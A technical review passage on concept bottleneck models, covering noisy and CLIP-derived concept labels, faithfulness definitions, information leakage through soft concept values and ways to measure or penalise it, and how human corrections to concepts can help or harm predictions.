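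| Dataset | Concepts | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, with some labels | Class accuracy, with some labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 24.43% | 75.84% | 63.53% | 81.45% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 58.85% | 95.63% | 77.48% | 98.47% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 49.02% | 90.14% | 81.13% | 93.20% |

The concept accuracies are low, even though the classifiers built on the same scores do well. The 24% for CUB can't be an ordinary yes-or-no accuracy, because most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird and answering "no" every time would score far higher. It therefore isn't comparable to the 95% that bottlenecks score on voted labels.

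On CUB, CLIP tends to mistakenly attribute a bird's main colour to every part. For one bird, CLIP gave its four highest scores to a yellow throat, a yellow upper tail, a yellow bill and a yellow undertail. A high CLIP score for "yellow breast" may therefore indicate little more than that the bird is mainly yellow.

To correct this, Selvaraj and colleagues add a trainable layer that adjusts CLIP's scores, and supply human concept labels for a few images per class. They use 30% of the concept labels for CUB (nine photographs of each species), 1.4% for AwA2 and 0.1% for RIVAL. A further loss makes concept scores more similar within a class and less similar between classes, which extends the effect of the few labels to the unlabelled images. On photographs of white blood cells, using half of the labels and a version of CLIP made for pathology, they raised accuracy on the cell attributes from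 42.56% to 64.19%.

These are large gains, but agreement with the labels can improve without the model getting better at seeing the concepts in the image. The loss that pulls a class together pushes the model to predict the male goldfinch's black cap for the female too. In the AwA2 examples, the corrected model's highest-scoring concepts for a chimpanzee include "smelly", "fast" and "strong". A photograph can't show a smell, so the model must have inferred that concept from the kind of animal.

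### A definition for the concept predictor alone

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a definition of faithfulness that ignores the label predictor. They consider models that keep a trained network f fixed and learn a projection π from its features to concept values. The projection is faithful if its weights minimise

E[L(π(f(x)), c)],

where L is the error in the concept values, c is the true concepts, and the average E runs over the data of the actual task. Leaving out the label predictor matters because, as these researchers showed with their synthetic shapes, a trained one can turn faulty concept values into right answers. It also separates this kind of faithfulness from leakage, and a projection can fail on either count without failing on the other.

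The definition of "faithful" is weaker than the word suggests. A unit only has to be the best projection available, so if the fixed network's features don't record breast colour, even a poor "yellow breast" unit can qualify. A unit can also qualify by detecting a different feature. If black caps and cone-shaped bills always occur together in the task's data, a bill detector minimises the error on "black cap" and counts as faithful, although it would fail Raman and colleagues' masking test. The definition guards against the problem the team studied, a mismatch between concept labels and the task.

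**Learning concepts on different data.** Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc bottlenecks can learn concepts from examples in another dataset. To test the risk of doing this, Schmalwasser and colleagues learned the same concepts from four kinds of picture and applied them to pictures of a single shape. The table's second column compares each learned concept direction with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows the results of applying the known correct rule to the predicted concepts.

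| Source of the concept examples | Match with the correct direction | Concept accuracy on the source | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several shapes, all with the concept | 0.97 | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Several shapes, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 0.47 | 98% | 77% | 21% |

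The last model has 98% concept accuracy on its own source, so testing it only there would not reveal the problem. Concept accuracy on the task is also misleading here. The last model scores 77% and the second 70%, but only the second supports nearly perfect classification. This is probably because the second model has the right directions and only its cut-offs between "yes" and "no" are off, and a rule that compares scores can still work despite that.

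Practitioners usually have no concept labels for their task, so they can't fill in such a table. Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't need them. They adapt a known result:

error on the task ≤ error on the source + d/2 + smaller terms,

where d measures how different the two sets of pictures are. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the sets apart and, if its error rate is ε, take d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is right 90% of the time, d/2 is 0.8. Since the error can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

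The estimate is better at ranking datasets. Its correlation with the real rise in concept error was above 0.9 on the shapes and above 0.85 on CUB. For CUB, the team learned bird concepts from Broden, a general collection of annotated images, after matching names such as "bill" and "beak". The CUB comparison involved only two datasets, and the method assumes that a concept's name means the same thing in both.

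### Wrong labels, random and systematic

Labels can also be wrong on the task's own pictures, especially labels from a vision-language model. Schmalwasser and colleagues show mathematically that the learned projection remains faithful if, for every concept and every feature of the network, the average of (label error × feature value) is zero. Random errors approximately meet this condition because they cancel out. But if a labeller marks "boat" whenever it detects water, its errors correlate with a feature, and the projection learns to detect water.

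When the team flipped 25% of the correct labels for the shapes at random, concept accuracy was still 98%, but with labels from CLIP it was 56%. For the first 50 concepts in CUB, the errors of three labelling models all correlated with the network's features, while random flips did not. Some of this correlation may come from CUB's annotators, whose own mistakes needn't be random.

They also suggest choosing between labelling models by the strength of the correlation, but their own results count against this. The average correlation was lowest for GroundingDINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), which would rank GroundingDINO best. Under the correct rule, however, the model trained on GroundingDINO's labels classified 4% of the shapes correctly, compared with 54% for CLIP's labels and 78% for DINOv3's.

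Random errors can also do harm. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random and trained Koh and colleagues' type of bottleneck on the resulting data. The "flatter" rows are for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that at each step finds the nearby weights with the highest loss and updates the model to lower the loss there. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

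| | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, concept accuracy | 96.52% | 91.63% | 85.42% |
| CUB, species accuracy | 74.31% | 50.35% | 3.99% |
| CUB, species accuracy, flatter | 78.96% | 54.21% | 4.95% |
| AwA2, class accuracy | 86.45% | 82.34% | 41.85% |
| AwA2, class accuracy, flatter | 87.75% | 85.73% | 46.53% |

At 40% noise, the bird model still predicted 85% of the concepts correctly but identified almost none of the species. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and the model was right on those only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the decision were all among that 23%.

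Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous. Or the model may have learned to answer "no" to nearly everything. It would then be right about the many features a bird lacks and wrong about the few it has, which are the ones that identify it. In either case, an average over all concepts hides the failure.

The two teams' results differ partly because of what they trained. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted a single linear layer to simple shapes, where random errors can average out. Park and colleagues trained a whole deep network on about 30 photographs per species, and a network of that size can memorise individual wrong labels. Human annotators' errors probably fall between random flips and CLIP's errors, since people are more likely to confuse yellow with buff than with black.

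Flatter training helped at every noise level, but it recovered only about 4 of the 24 points the bird model lost at 20% noise, and less than 1 of the 70 lost at 40%.

### Tying concepts to regions and objects

Another remedy is to train the model to detect each concept in the part of the image where it appears. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept a *prototype*, a vector that represents how the concept typically looks in a small patch of an image. CLIP scores how well each patch matches each concept's phrase, and these scores determine which patches each prototype can learn from. For each concept, an added loss penalises the difference between a map of the patches that raise the concept's value and a map of the patches that resemble its prototype. Training doesn't require anyone to mark where the concepts appear.

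Jeon and colleagues report that their method locates concepts better than VLG-CBM and the label-free CBM do, with comparable classification accuracy. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the concepts that contributed most to each decision were present in the picture. Their model had the highest share of concepts judged present on birds, other animals and skin diseases, but VLG-CBM did better on cars.

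Part of the localisation evidence is biased in favour of the trained model. It uses Grad-CAM, a saliency method that multiplies a network's features by their average effect on the output, and the training loss adjusts nearly the same quantity. The deletion test is more independent. It blacks out the marked box around a concept's body part or lesion and measures how far the concept's value falls. If a model predicted "barred tail" from the head, blacking out the tail would change the value little.

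A loss on patches of features also can't fully guarantee locality, because in the last layers of a deep network the features for one patch depend on a much wider area of the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model rules out distant evidence, but with voted labels it still predicted many body concepts from the wrong part.

In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) give each concept its own learned query, which gathers the visual features relevant to that concept. They also train the concepts against one another, because separate yes-or-no losses ignore that some concepts exclude others. For example, a bird's breast can't be both plain yellow and plain black.

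A model can attach concepts to objects instead of regions. In Yi and colleagues' table of shapes, "red" is a property of one particular cube, so it can't come from a red ball elsewhere in the picture. The same approach would stop a yellow flower from activating "yellow breast", but a yellow tail could still activate it, because the tail and breast belong to the same bird. Separating them would take a detector for body parts.

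## How concept values carry hidden information

A unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, even when it responds to the right part of the bird. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and a model gives "black wings" a value of 0.95 for every photograph of one species and 0.85 for every photograph of the other. The true concept is "yes" for both, so it carries 0 bits of information about the species. The model's soft value carries 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species in every photograph, but a reader sees the same explanation, "black wings", for both.

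### Leakage about the task and between concepts

Let Y be the output, Cᵢ the true value of concept i, and Ĉᵢ the value the model predicts. *Task leakage* occurs when the predicted value carries more information about the output than the true value does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In the example, the two sides are 1 bit and 0 bits. The value can leak information even if it doesn't separate the species perfectly. If the model outputs 0.95 for 90% of the first species and 10% of the second, and 0.85 for the rest, the value still leaks 0.53 bits.

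*Inter-concept leakage* is the same kind of excess between two concepts, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). Suppose black wings and long tails occur independently, but the model gives slightly higher values for "black wings" to birds with long tails. The wing value then also carries information about tail length, even after someone corrects the tail concept.

Leaked information can have little to do with the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that labels a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't reduce task accuracy, and often raises it, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem.

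### Predicting odd and even from absent digits

The clearest demonstration uses concepts that can't help with the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both was "no" for every image, so a label predictor given the true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. Given the soft values from a trained concept predictor, it was right 69% of the time.

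Joint training does not explain this, because Mahinpei and colleagues trained the two stages in sequence. They finished training the concept predictor before introducing the task of telling odd from even.

The information came from how a network computes a probability. The value for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 0 and a 7 are both clearly not a 4, but they lie at different distances from that boundary, which reflect their shapes. The "is a 4" values had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone can tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

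A well-trained concept predictor approximates P(Cᵢ = 1 | x), the probability that a concept is present given the whole photograph. Suppose photographers usually catch one black-winged bird species in flight and another on a branch with its wings folded. If folded wings are harder to make out, the predictor may give "black wings" a probability of 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second, and both may be reasonable estimates of its uncertainty. In sequential training, the label predictor then learns to predict species from these values, so it can come to associate 0.85 with the second species.

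With independent training, the concept predictor's outputs may still differ between the species, but the label predictor learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn which species the difference indicates.

### How much gets through

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concepts with no meaning. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7. Below, "hard" means that the label predictor received yes-or-no values, and "soft" means that it received the concept predictor's probabilities.

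| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network that received the pixels directly scored 99%. Only the last column meets the definition of task leakage. The hard column reflects a different problem: even meaningless yes-or-no labels can carry a good deal of information about an image when there are enough of them.

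Design choices unrelated to the concepts also change the amount of hidden information. In an artificial task with two input features and three concepts, the true concepts predicted the output with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained bottleneck reached 95.9% when the concept predictor passed on unrestricted numbers, and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to the range from 0 to 1. A network without concepts reached 99.3%. Most of the improvement from chance accuracy (about 60%) to 95.9% came from information that the true concepts lack, so comparing only 95.9% with 99.3% could make the concepts seem well suited to the task.

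Leakage gets worse when a relevant concept is missing. In another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The signs of two numbers alone allow at most 75% accuracy, because the answer depends on the third number when the first two have different signs. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two signs as concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two units also carried information about the sign of the missing number. Given a random case where that number was positive and another where it was negative, each unit ranked the two correctly with probability of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 by chance.

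Adding a third, unnamed unit to hold the missing concept didn't solve the problem. Across repeated training runs, the unit didn't consistently learn the missing sign, and it sometimes encoded information about the two named concepts instead.

Another idea is to make the concept values uncorrelated. Concept whitening, a method from 2020 that Rudin helped develop, rotates and rescales a network's features so that each named concept lines up with its own direction and no two directions are correlated. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict any of their three concepts from any of the directions, partly because correlation only measures straight-line relationships. For example, if v is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, v and v² have zero correlation even though v determines v².

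### Measuring leakage in bits

The two quantities in the definition of leakage are hard to estimate. Soft concept values are continuous, so it isn't possible to simply count how often each value occurs with each species. One option is to sort the values into bins, but the estimate then depends on the number of bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the values 0.85 and 0.95 fall into the same bin and the estimated leakage is 0. With a million bins, nearly every photograph has its own bin, and the estimate is the full 1 bit even if the values are random noise.

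Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use classifiers instead of bins. They define leakage for the whole set of concepts at once, as the information that the predicted values add when the true ones are already known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

They estimate the first term by training a classifier to predict the output from the true concepts, then averaging −log p over the test examples, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. They estimate the second term the same way, using a second classifier that also receives the predicted concept values.

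The estimated leakage depends heavily on how confident the classifiers are. For the two black-winged species, the first classifier can only give each species a 50% probability, so the first term is 1 bit. Suppose the second classifier picks the right species for 90% of the birds. If its confidence is always 90%, the second term is 0.47 bits and the estimated leakage is 0.53 bits. If its confidence is always 99.9%, the heavy penalty for its mistakes raises the second term to almost 1 bit, and the estimate falls to almost 0. At 99.99% confidence, the estimate is −0.33 bits, but an amount of information can't be negative. Makonnen and colleagues therefore rescale each classifier's confidence to match how often it is right.

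They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information went into the concept values. As they reduced that information, the estimates fell in nearly all settings. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave steadier estimates than neural networks or random forests. Some estimates were still negative, and noise and the number of concepts also affected them. The experiments are good evidence that the measure can rank models by leakage under controlled conditions, but weaker evidence that a particular estimate, such as 0.3 bits, is close to the true amount.

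Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure each concept separately. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives their score for task leakage as

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

Dividing by H(Y) makes tasks with different numbers of classes easier to compare. For the two black-winged species, the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A corresponding score for each pair of concepts measures inter-concept leakage.

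The two measures can give different results. Makonnen and colleagues' measure can't exceed H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains when the true concepts are known. On CUB with voted labels, this limit is zero because the 112 concepts determine the species. The measured leakage would therefore be zero even if every concept value encoded the species in its decimals. The separate scores would detect this leakage, because a single true concept gives little information about the species.

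Scoring each concept separately misses information that only a combination of concepts reveals. Suppose the decimals of "black wings" and "long tail" are both high or both low for one species, while for the other species one is high and one is low. If all four patterns are equally common, neither value alone gives any information about the species, but the two together identify it. A unit also scores zero if it loses as much information through mistakes as it gains through leakage.

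Leakage can be measured from classifier accuracy, without estimating information in bits. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* ranks the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the label, then trains linear classifiers on the weakest concept, the weakest two, and so on, using both the predicted and the true concept values. If the classifiers are more accurate with the predicted values, those values probably leak information, and the score is the average gap in accuracy. This score is easy to compute but detects only leaked information that a linear classifier can use.

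All three measures describe what the concept values contain, so a high score doesn't show that the label predictor uses the information.

### What the remedies cost

**Hard concepts.** Rounding 0.95 and 0.85 gives 1 for both species and removes the leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels. A soft bottleneck still scored well, while a hard one fell to about 50%, as expected for unrelated concepts. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, so the paper runs the concept predictor repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and averages the rounded results. Averaging soft results instead gave higher accuracy, which the paper attributes to leakage.

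Hard values can still leak information through their mistakes. A model could mark "black wings" as absent for one of the two species, which would tell them apart perfectly. Unlike leakage through soft values, this lowers concept accuracy, so a test can find it. If a yes-or-no concept is wrong 3% of the time, its mistakes can carry at most 0.19 bits. But over 112 concepts the limit is about 22 bits, and 8 bits are enough to distinguish 200 species.

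Removing the leakage lowers accuracy by roughly the amount the leakage was adding. With the 100 random digit concepts, the drop was 14 points. On CUB, whose voted concepts are complete, Koh and colleagues found that independent training was about 4 points less accurate than joint training.

**Predicting concepts in order.** Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), try to supply by other means what hard concepts lose. They blame leakage on two shortcomings, a concept list that leaves out relevant information and a concept predictor that is too simple. Their autoregressive predictor computes each concept from the input and the concepts before it:

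p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_k₋₁).

Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a goldfinch, with a black cap and a cone-shaped bill, or a warbler, with neither. An ordinary predictor gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If the model then draws a yes or no for each concept separately, half of the draws have only one feature and fit neither species. The autoregressive predictor draws the cap first and then draws the bill based on that result, so hard values can preserve the link between the two.

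Havasi and colleagues add unnamed concepts to capture information that no named concept covers, which is meant to recover accuracy. The main drawbacks are that the unnamed concepts are a side channel, passing information to the final prediction in a form people can't read, and that predicting concepts one after another is slow.

**Penalising leakage during training.** *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) introduces f-CBM, which classifies articles or images and adds the following penalty for each concept to its training loss:

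([I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))².

Squaring the difference also penalises a concept value that carries less information than it should. f-CBM estimates how often each value occurs, both overall and within each class, by replacing each value with a narrow bell curve and adding the curves up. Training has to calculate how a tiny change in a value would change the penalty, which is possible with this smooth estimate but not with bins.

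On N24News, a collection of news articles with photographs, the penalty cut the leakage score from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. Early in training, values for the concept "athletic performance" clearly differed between articles on food, music and technology, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Later, the three sets of values nearly merged. Leakage between concepts also fell, even though the penalty doesn't target it.

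The model's second defence against leakage is a label predictor that learns a separate curve for each concept instead of a single weight, so the concept values don't have to be distorted to compensate for a linear predictor. This change reduced the leakage score from 0.208 to 0.145 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

The next table compares the complete model with two alternatives. AG News is a text-only dataset, and the bird rows use 15 of CUB's 200 species. Each pair of numbers shows accuracy, then the task leakage score.

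| Dataset and backbone | Black box | Independent training | Label-free CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, CLIP-base | 90.6% | 86.6%, 0.028 | 91.0%, 0.212 | 90.6%, 0.005 |
| N24News, CLIP-base | 98.5% | 97.3%, 0.027 | 98.1%, 0.388 | 97.7%, 0.005 |
| Birds, CLIP-base | 91.3% | 66.2%, 0.032 | 69.8%, 0.063 | 79.3%, 0.026 |
| Birds, CLIP-large | 95.8% | 72.3%, 0.025 | 76.7%, 0.086 | 85.3%, 0.045 |

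On news, f-CBM scores less than a point below the black box. On birds, it scores 12 points below with the smaller backbone and 10.5 below with the larger one, though it remains well ahead of the other two bottlenecks. The f-CBM team claims the lowest leakage by a large margin across all datasets and backbones, but independent training leaks less on birds with the larger backbone.

The low scores also call for some caution because the "true" concept values in these experiments are similarity scores from trained networks. If the reference values for "black wings" were 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for the other, a model could reproduce them exactly and its measured leakage would be zero. A low score shows that training added little hidden information to the labels, but it doesn't measure how much they already held. f-CBM also trains on nearly the same quantity that the team uses to evaluate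 it, so a combination of concepts could still carry information that neither the penalty nor the score detects.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Few real concept lists are complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. If the list is incomplete, a model can be accurate only if information outside the named concepts also reaches the output. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather control that information than block it.

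He calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which a person replaces when correcting the concept, and a residual Rᵢ, which the correction leaves unchanged. The split must meet two conditions, in which R stands for all the residuals together.

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything in the input X that helps to predict the output and that the true concepts leave out.
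- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where "−i" means all the concepts except i. Given everything else in the bottleneck, the replaceable part adds as much about the output as the true concept would.

The original "black wings" value fails this test. Its 0.95 combines the answer "yes" with a hint about the species, so replacing it with 1 removes the hint. If the model stored the answer and the hint as separate numbers, a person could change the answer without affecting the hint.

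To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss that the model would have after someone replaced every concept with its true value:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change the first term, so it can lower this value only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the information that the residuals add about the label. This proves that the loss favours sufficiency. The proof assumes localisation, which Espinosa Zarlenga expects because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. He argues that reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

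His experiments support this hypothesis but don't prove it. In one, he chose units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with true concept values during training, without applying a concept loss to them. The trained network responded to corrections, and the units tracked their paired concepts reasonably well, scoring 80.8% on a ranking measure where chance is 50%.

His main comparison is between two models on CUB, using only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model has 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 concepts and is trained with a strong weight on L_int. The other is an independently trained bottleneck, which he treats as free of leakage.

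| Model | Species accuracy | Concept ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 47.61% | 93.90% |
| 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% |

The leaky model's accuracy also rose when he corrected its concepts, while similar models without L_int hardly responded to corrections. This is strong evidence against the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, and it shows how much a strict bottleneck can lose when most of its concepts are missing. It is less relevant to information hidden in a concept's own value, because these 500 units are an explicit side channel, separate from the concepts. However, he reports that L_int also made two designs without separate units respond to corrections: concept embedding models and bottlenecks that pass on logits.

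Leakage may let a model rely on misleading patterns in its training data, and may make corrections less reliable when the data change. He considers both concerns legitimate but regards misleading patterns as a problem with neural networks in general.

### Can a reader still reconstruct the decision?

Critics of leakage, including Havasi and colleagues, argue that a reader who inspects a leaky model's concepts can't work out how it reached its output. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that an incomplete concept list causes this problem, since a model with such a list can't fully explain its predictions even without leakage. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that human experts often give partial explanations too.

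His answer conflates explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's decision. A strict model with hard values whose only concept is "black wings" can't tell the two species apart, so it is wrong half the time. But a reader who knows the concept and the weights can reconstruct its output exactly, so the explanation accounts fully for the model's decision even though it doesn't account for the bird's species. The defect that the critics describe occurs only in the leaky model, where the same explanation accompanies two different outputs and the reader can't tell why they differ.

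For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compares the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in his two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent bottlenecks that started from different random weights. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. The leaky model therefore gives its largest weights to mostly the same named concepts as the strict one.

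Listing the top five concepts behind a model's prediction doesn't show that those concepts determine its decisions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the five concepts each contribute 2 to a species' score, for a total of 10, and that the 500 unnamed units each contribute 0.05. The unnamed units then add 25, although none of them appears in the top five. The unnamed units do seem to matter a great deal, since the leaky model's accuracy at identifying birds was 26 percentage points higher with nearly the same concept accuracy.

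Mahinpei and colleagues showed, mostly with digits and artificial data, that soft values carry hidden information and that a label predictor will use it. They did not show that every model that leaks must give misleading explanations. Debot and Marra's replacement test could help settle whether a particular model's explanations mislead. Replacing the values of the 500 unnamed units with values from other photographs would show which birds the model still identifies from its named concepts, and for which birds the readable explanation omits information that decided the answer.

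## What happens when a person corrects a concept

Hidden information matters most when someone tries to correct a model. After a correction like the birdwatcher's change to "black cap", only the label predictor runs again. Its new output depends only on the stated concepts, unless a side channel or the remaining concept values carry other information from the photograph.

### Corrections on x-rays and birds

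Koh and colleagues simulated the person by taking corrections from the dataset's own concept labels, which is equivalent to having an expert who never makes a mistake. On knee x-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order that they had chosen using separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

The training scheme changed how much corrections helped. The independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor had trained on true concept values, unlike those of the other two models. The joint model that gave the concept loss too little weight got slightly worse when corrected.

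Koh and colleagues also found that a linear label predictor gained less from corrections than a small neural network, although the two had similar accuracy beforehand. They could not explain the difference, but it means that task accuracy and concept accuracy together don't predict how well a model will respond to a person's corrections.

The sequential and joint models for birds pass on logits, so each "yes" or "no" correction had to be converted into a logit. Koh and colleagues used the concept's 95th percentile logit over the training photographs for "yes" and its 5th percentile for "no". If those percentiles were 3 and −6 for "black cap", a "yes" would enter the model as 3. They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept, and they skipped any body part that the dataset marked as not visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only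 after several groups of corrections. They made the corrections in random order, so many were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

### Choosing which concept to correct

An expert's time is limited, so the order in which they correct concepts matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several rules for choosing which concept to correct next. The table shows three of these rules applied to the goldfinch from the first section, whose three concepts had predicted values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The true value of each is 1.

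| Rule | Yellow breast | Black cap | Cone-shaped bill | Corrected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: 1 / distance from 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 | Bill |
| Contribution: value × total size of its weights | 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | Breast |
| Actual error: distance from the true value | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Cap |

Correcting the bill gives scores of 3.6 for the goldfinch and 2.4 for the warbler, so the uncertainty rule fixes this prediction with one question. The third rule needs the true values in advance, so it can only serve as a benchmark for the others.

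On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 in order of uncertainty. Correcting whole groups of related concepts at once took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. Sharing a budget of corrections across many photographs also helped, so that difficult birds got more of them.

A more complex rule tries both "no" and "yes" for each concept, measures how far each answer would move the output, and weights the two results by the concept's predicted probability. This rule did best on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs with expert concept labels, but it beat random order by less than the uncertainty rule did on CUB. With 112 concepts, it runs the label predictor 226 times, which still takes few resources compared with asking an expert.

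A model can also reduce the number of questions a person has to answer by using each correction to update related concepts. In the stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, confirming the black cap raised the probability of a cone-shaped bill from 0.6 to about 0.85. Mistakes spread too. By the same arithmetic, wrongly answering that the cap was absent would lower the probability of a cone-shaped bill to about 0.29, so both concepts would count as evidence against a goldfinch.

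### True corrections that make the output worse

The contribution rule in the table selects the yellow breast first. Raising its value from 0.9 to the true value of 1 adds 0.1 to the goldfinch's score and 0.4 to the warbler's, so the goldfinch, the right answer, falls further behind. If the model had given the bill 0.7 instead of 0.6, its first answer would have been right, with 2.85 for the goldfinch and 2.7 for the warbler. Correcting the breast would then have changed the scores to 2.95 and 3.1 and the output to "warbler".

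The low value for the breast had been offsetting the low values for the cap and bill, so correcting it removed one error but left the other two. Correcting all three concepts gives scores of 4.5 and 2 and removes the harm. This example involves no leakage or side channel.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study how corrections can do harm in models that use unnamed numbers alongside the concepts. They define harm as a rise in average task loss compared with making no corrections, and they distinguish harm after correcting every concept from harm after correcting only some. The second kind matters more in practice, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

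One explanation for why a correction can fail is that it changes the named concept but leaves the unnamed numbers as they were. Suppose a model always misses a bird's black cap in deep shadow, and one of its unnamed numbers records the shadow. The label predictor can learn that "no cap" together with "shadow" means goldfinch. When a birdwatcher changes the cap to "yes", the label predictor receives "cap" together with "shadow", a combination that never occurred in training, so its answer is unpredictable.

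Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss trains the model to be right after every concept is corrected, but not when only some have been. Verghese and colleagues also prove that his two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harm. They construct cases in which one condition holds exactly and the other holds arbitrarily closely, yet corrections raise the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

In a test on CUB, models were trained on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and the concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. When the models were trained without an extra loss term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the task loss by 0.0198 on average. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, it lowered the task loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the task loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Corrections did more harm when the concept set left out more of the information needed to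 identify the species.

Their remedy is a second penalty, which compares the loss before and after one more correction:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after − loss before).

The penalty is zero if the correction helps or makes no difference, but it would have applied to the yellow breast correction. Adding the penalty reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average worst rise in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while species accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

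The 91.2% overstates the harm, because any rise in loss counts, however small, and the average worst rise was about a quarter of the 0.0198. But the loss is averaged over all the test photographs, so an order that counts as harmless can still worsen the prediction for particular birds. The orders were also random, whereas a person would choose what to correct.

Some harm comes from how people enter corrections. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure* describes a common habit of entering "no" when a body part is out of view. That answer can be wrong, since a black tern has black wings even if the photograph doesn't show them. On photographs where the model had predicted every concept correctly, this habit raised the error to more than seven times its original level.

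Voted labels cause a related problem. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and the vote labels them all black. When a person corrects the label to white for one of those few, the model can miss the species, even though entering black would help it identify the bird.

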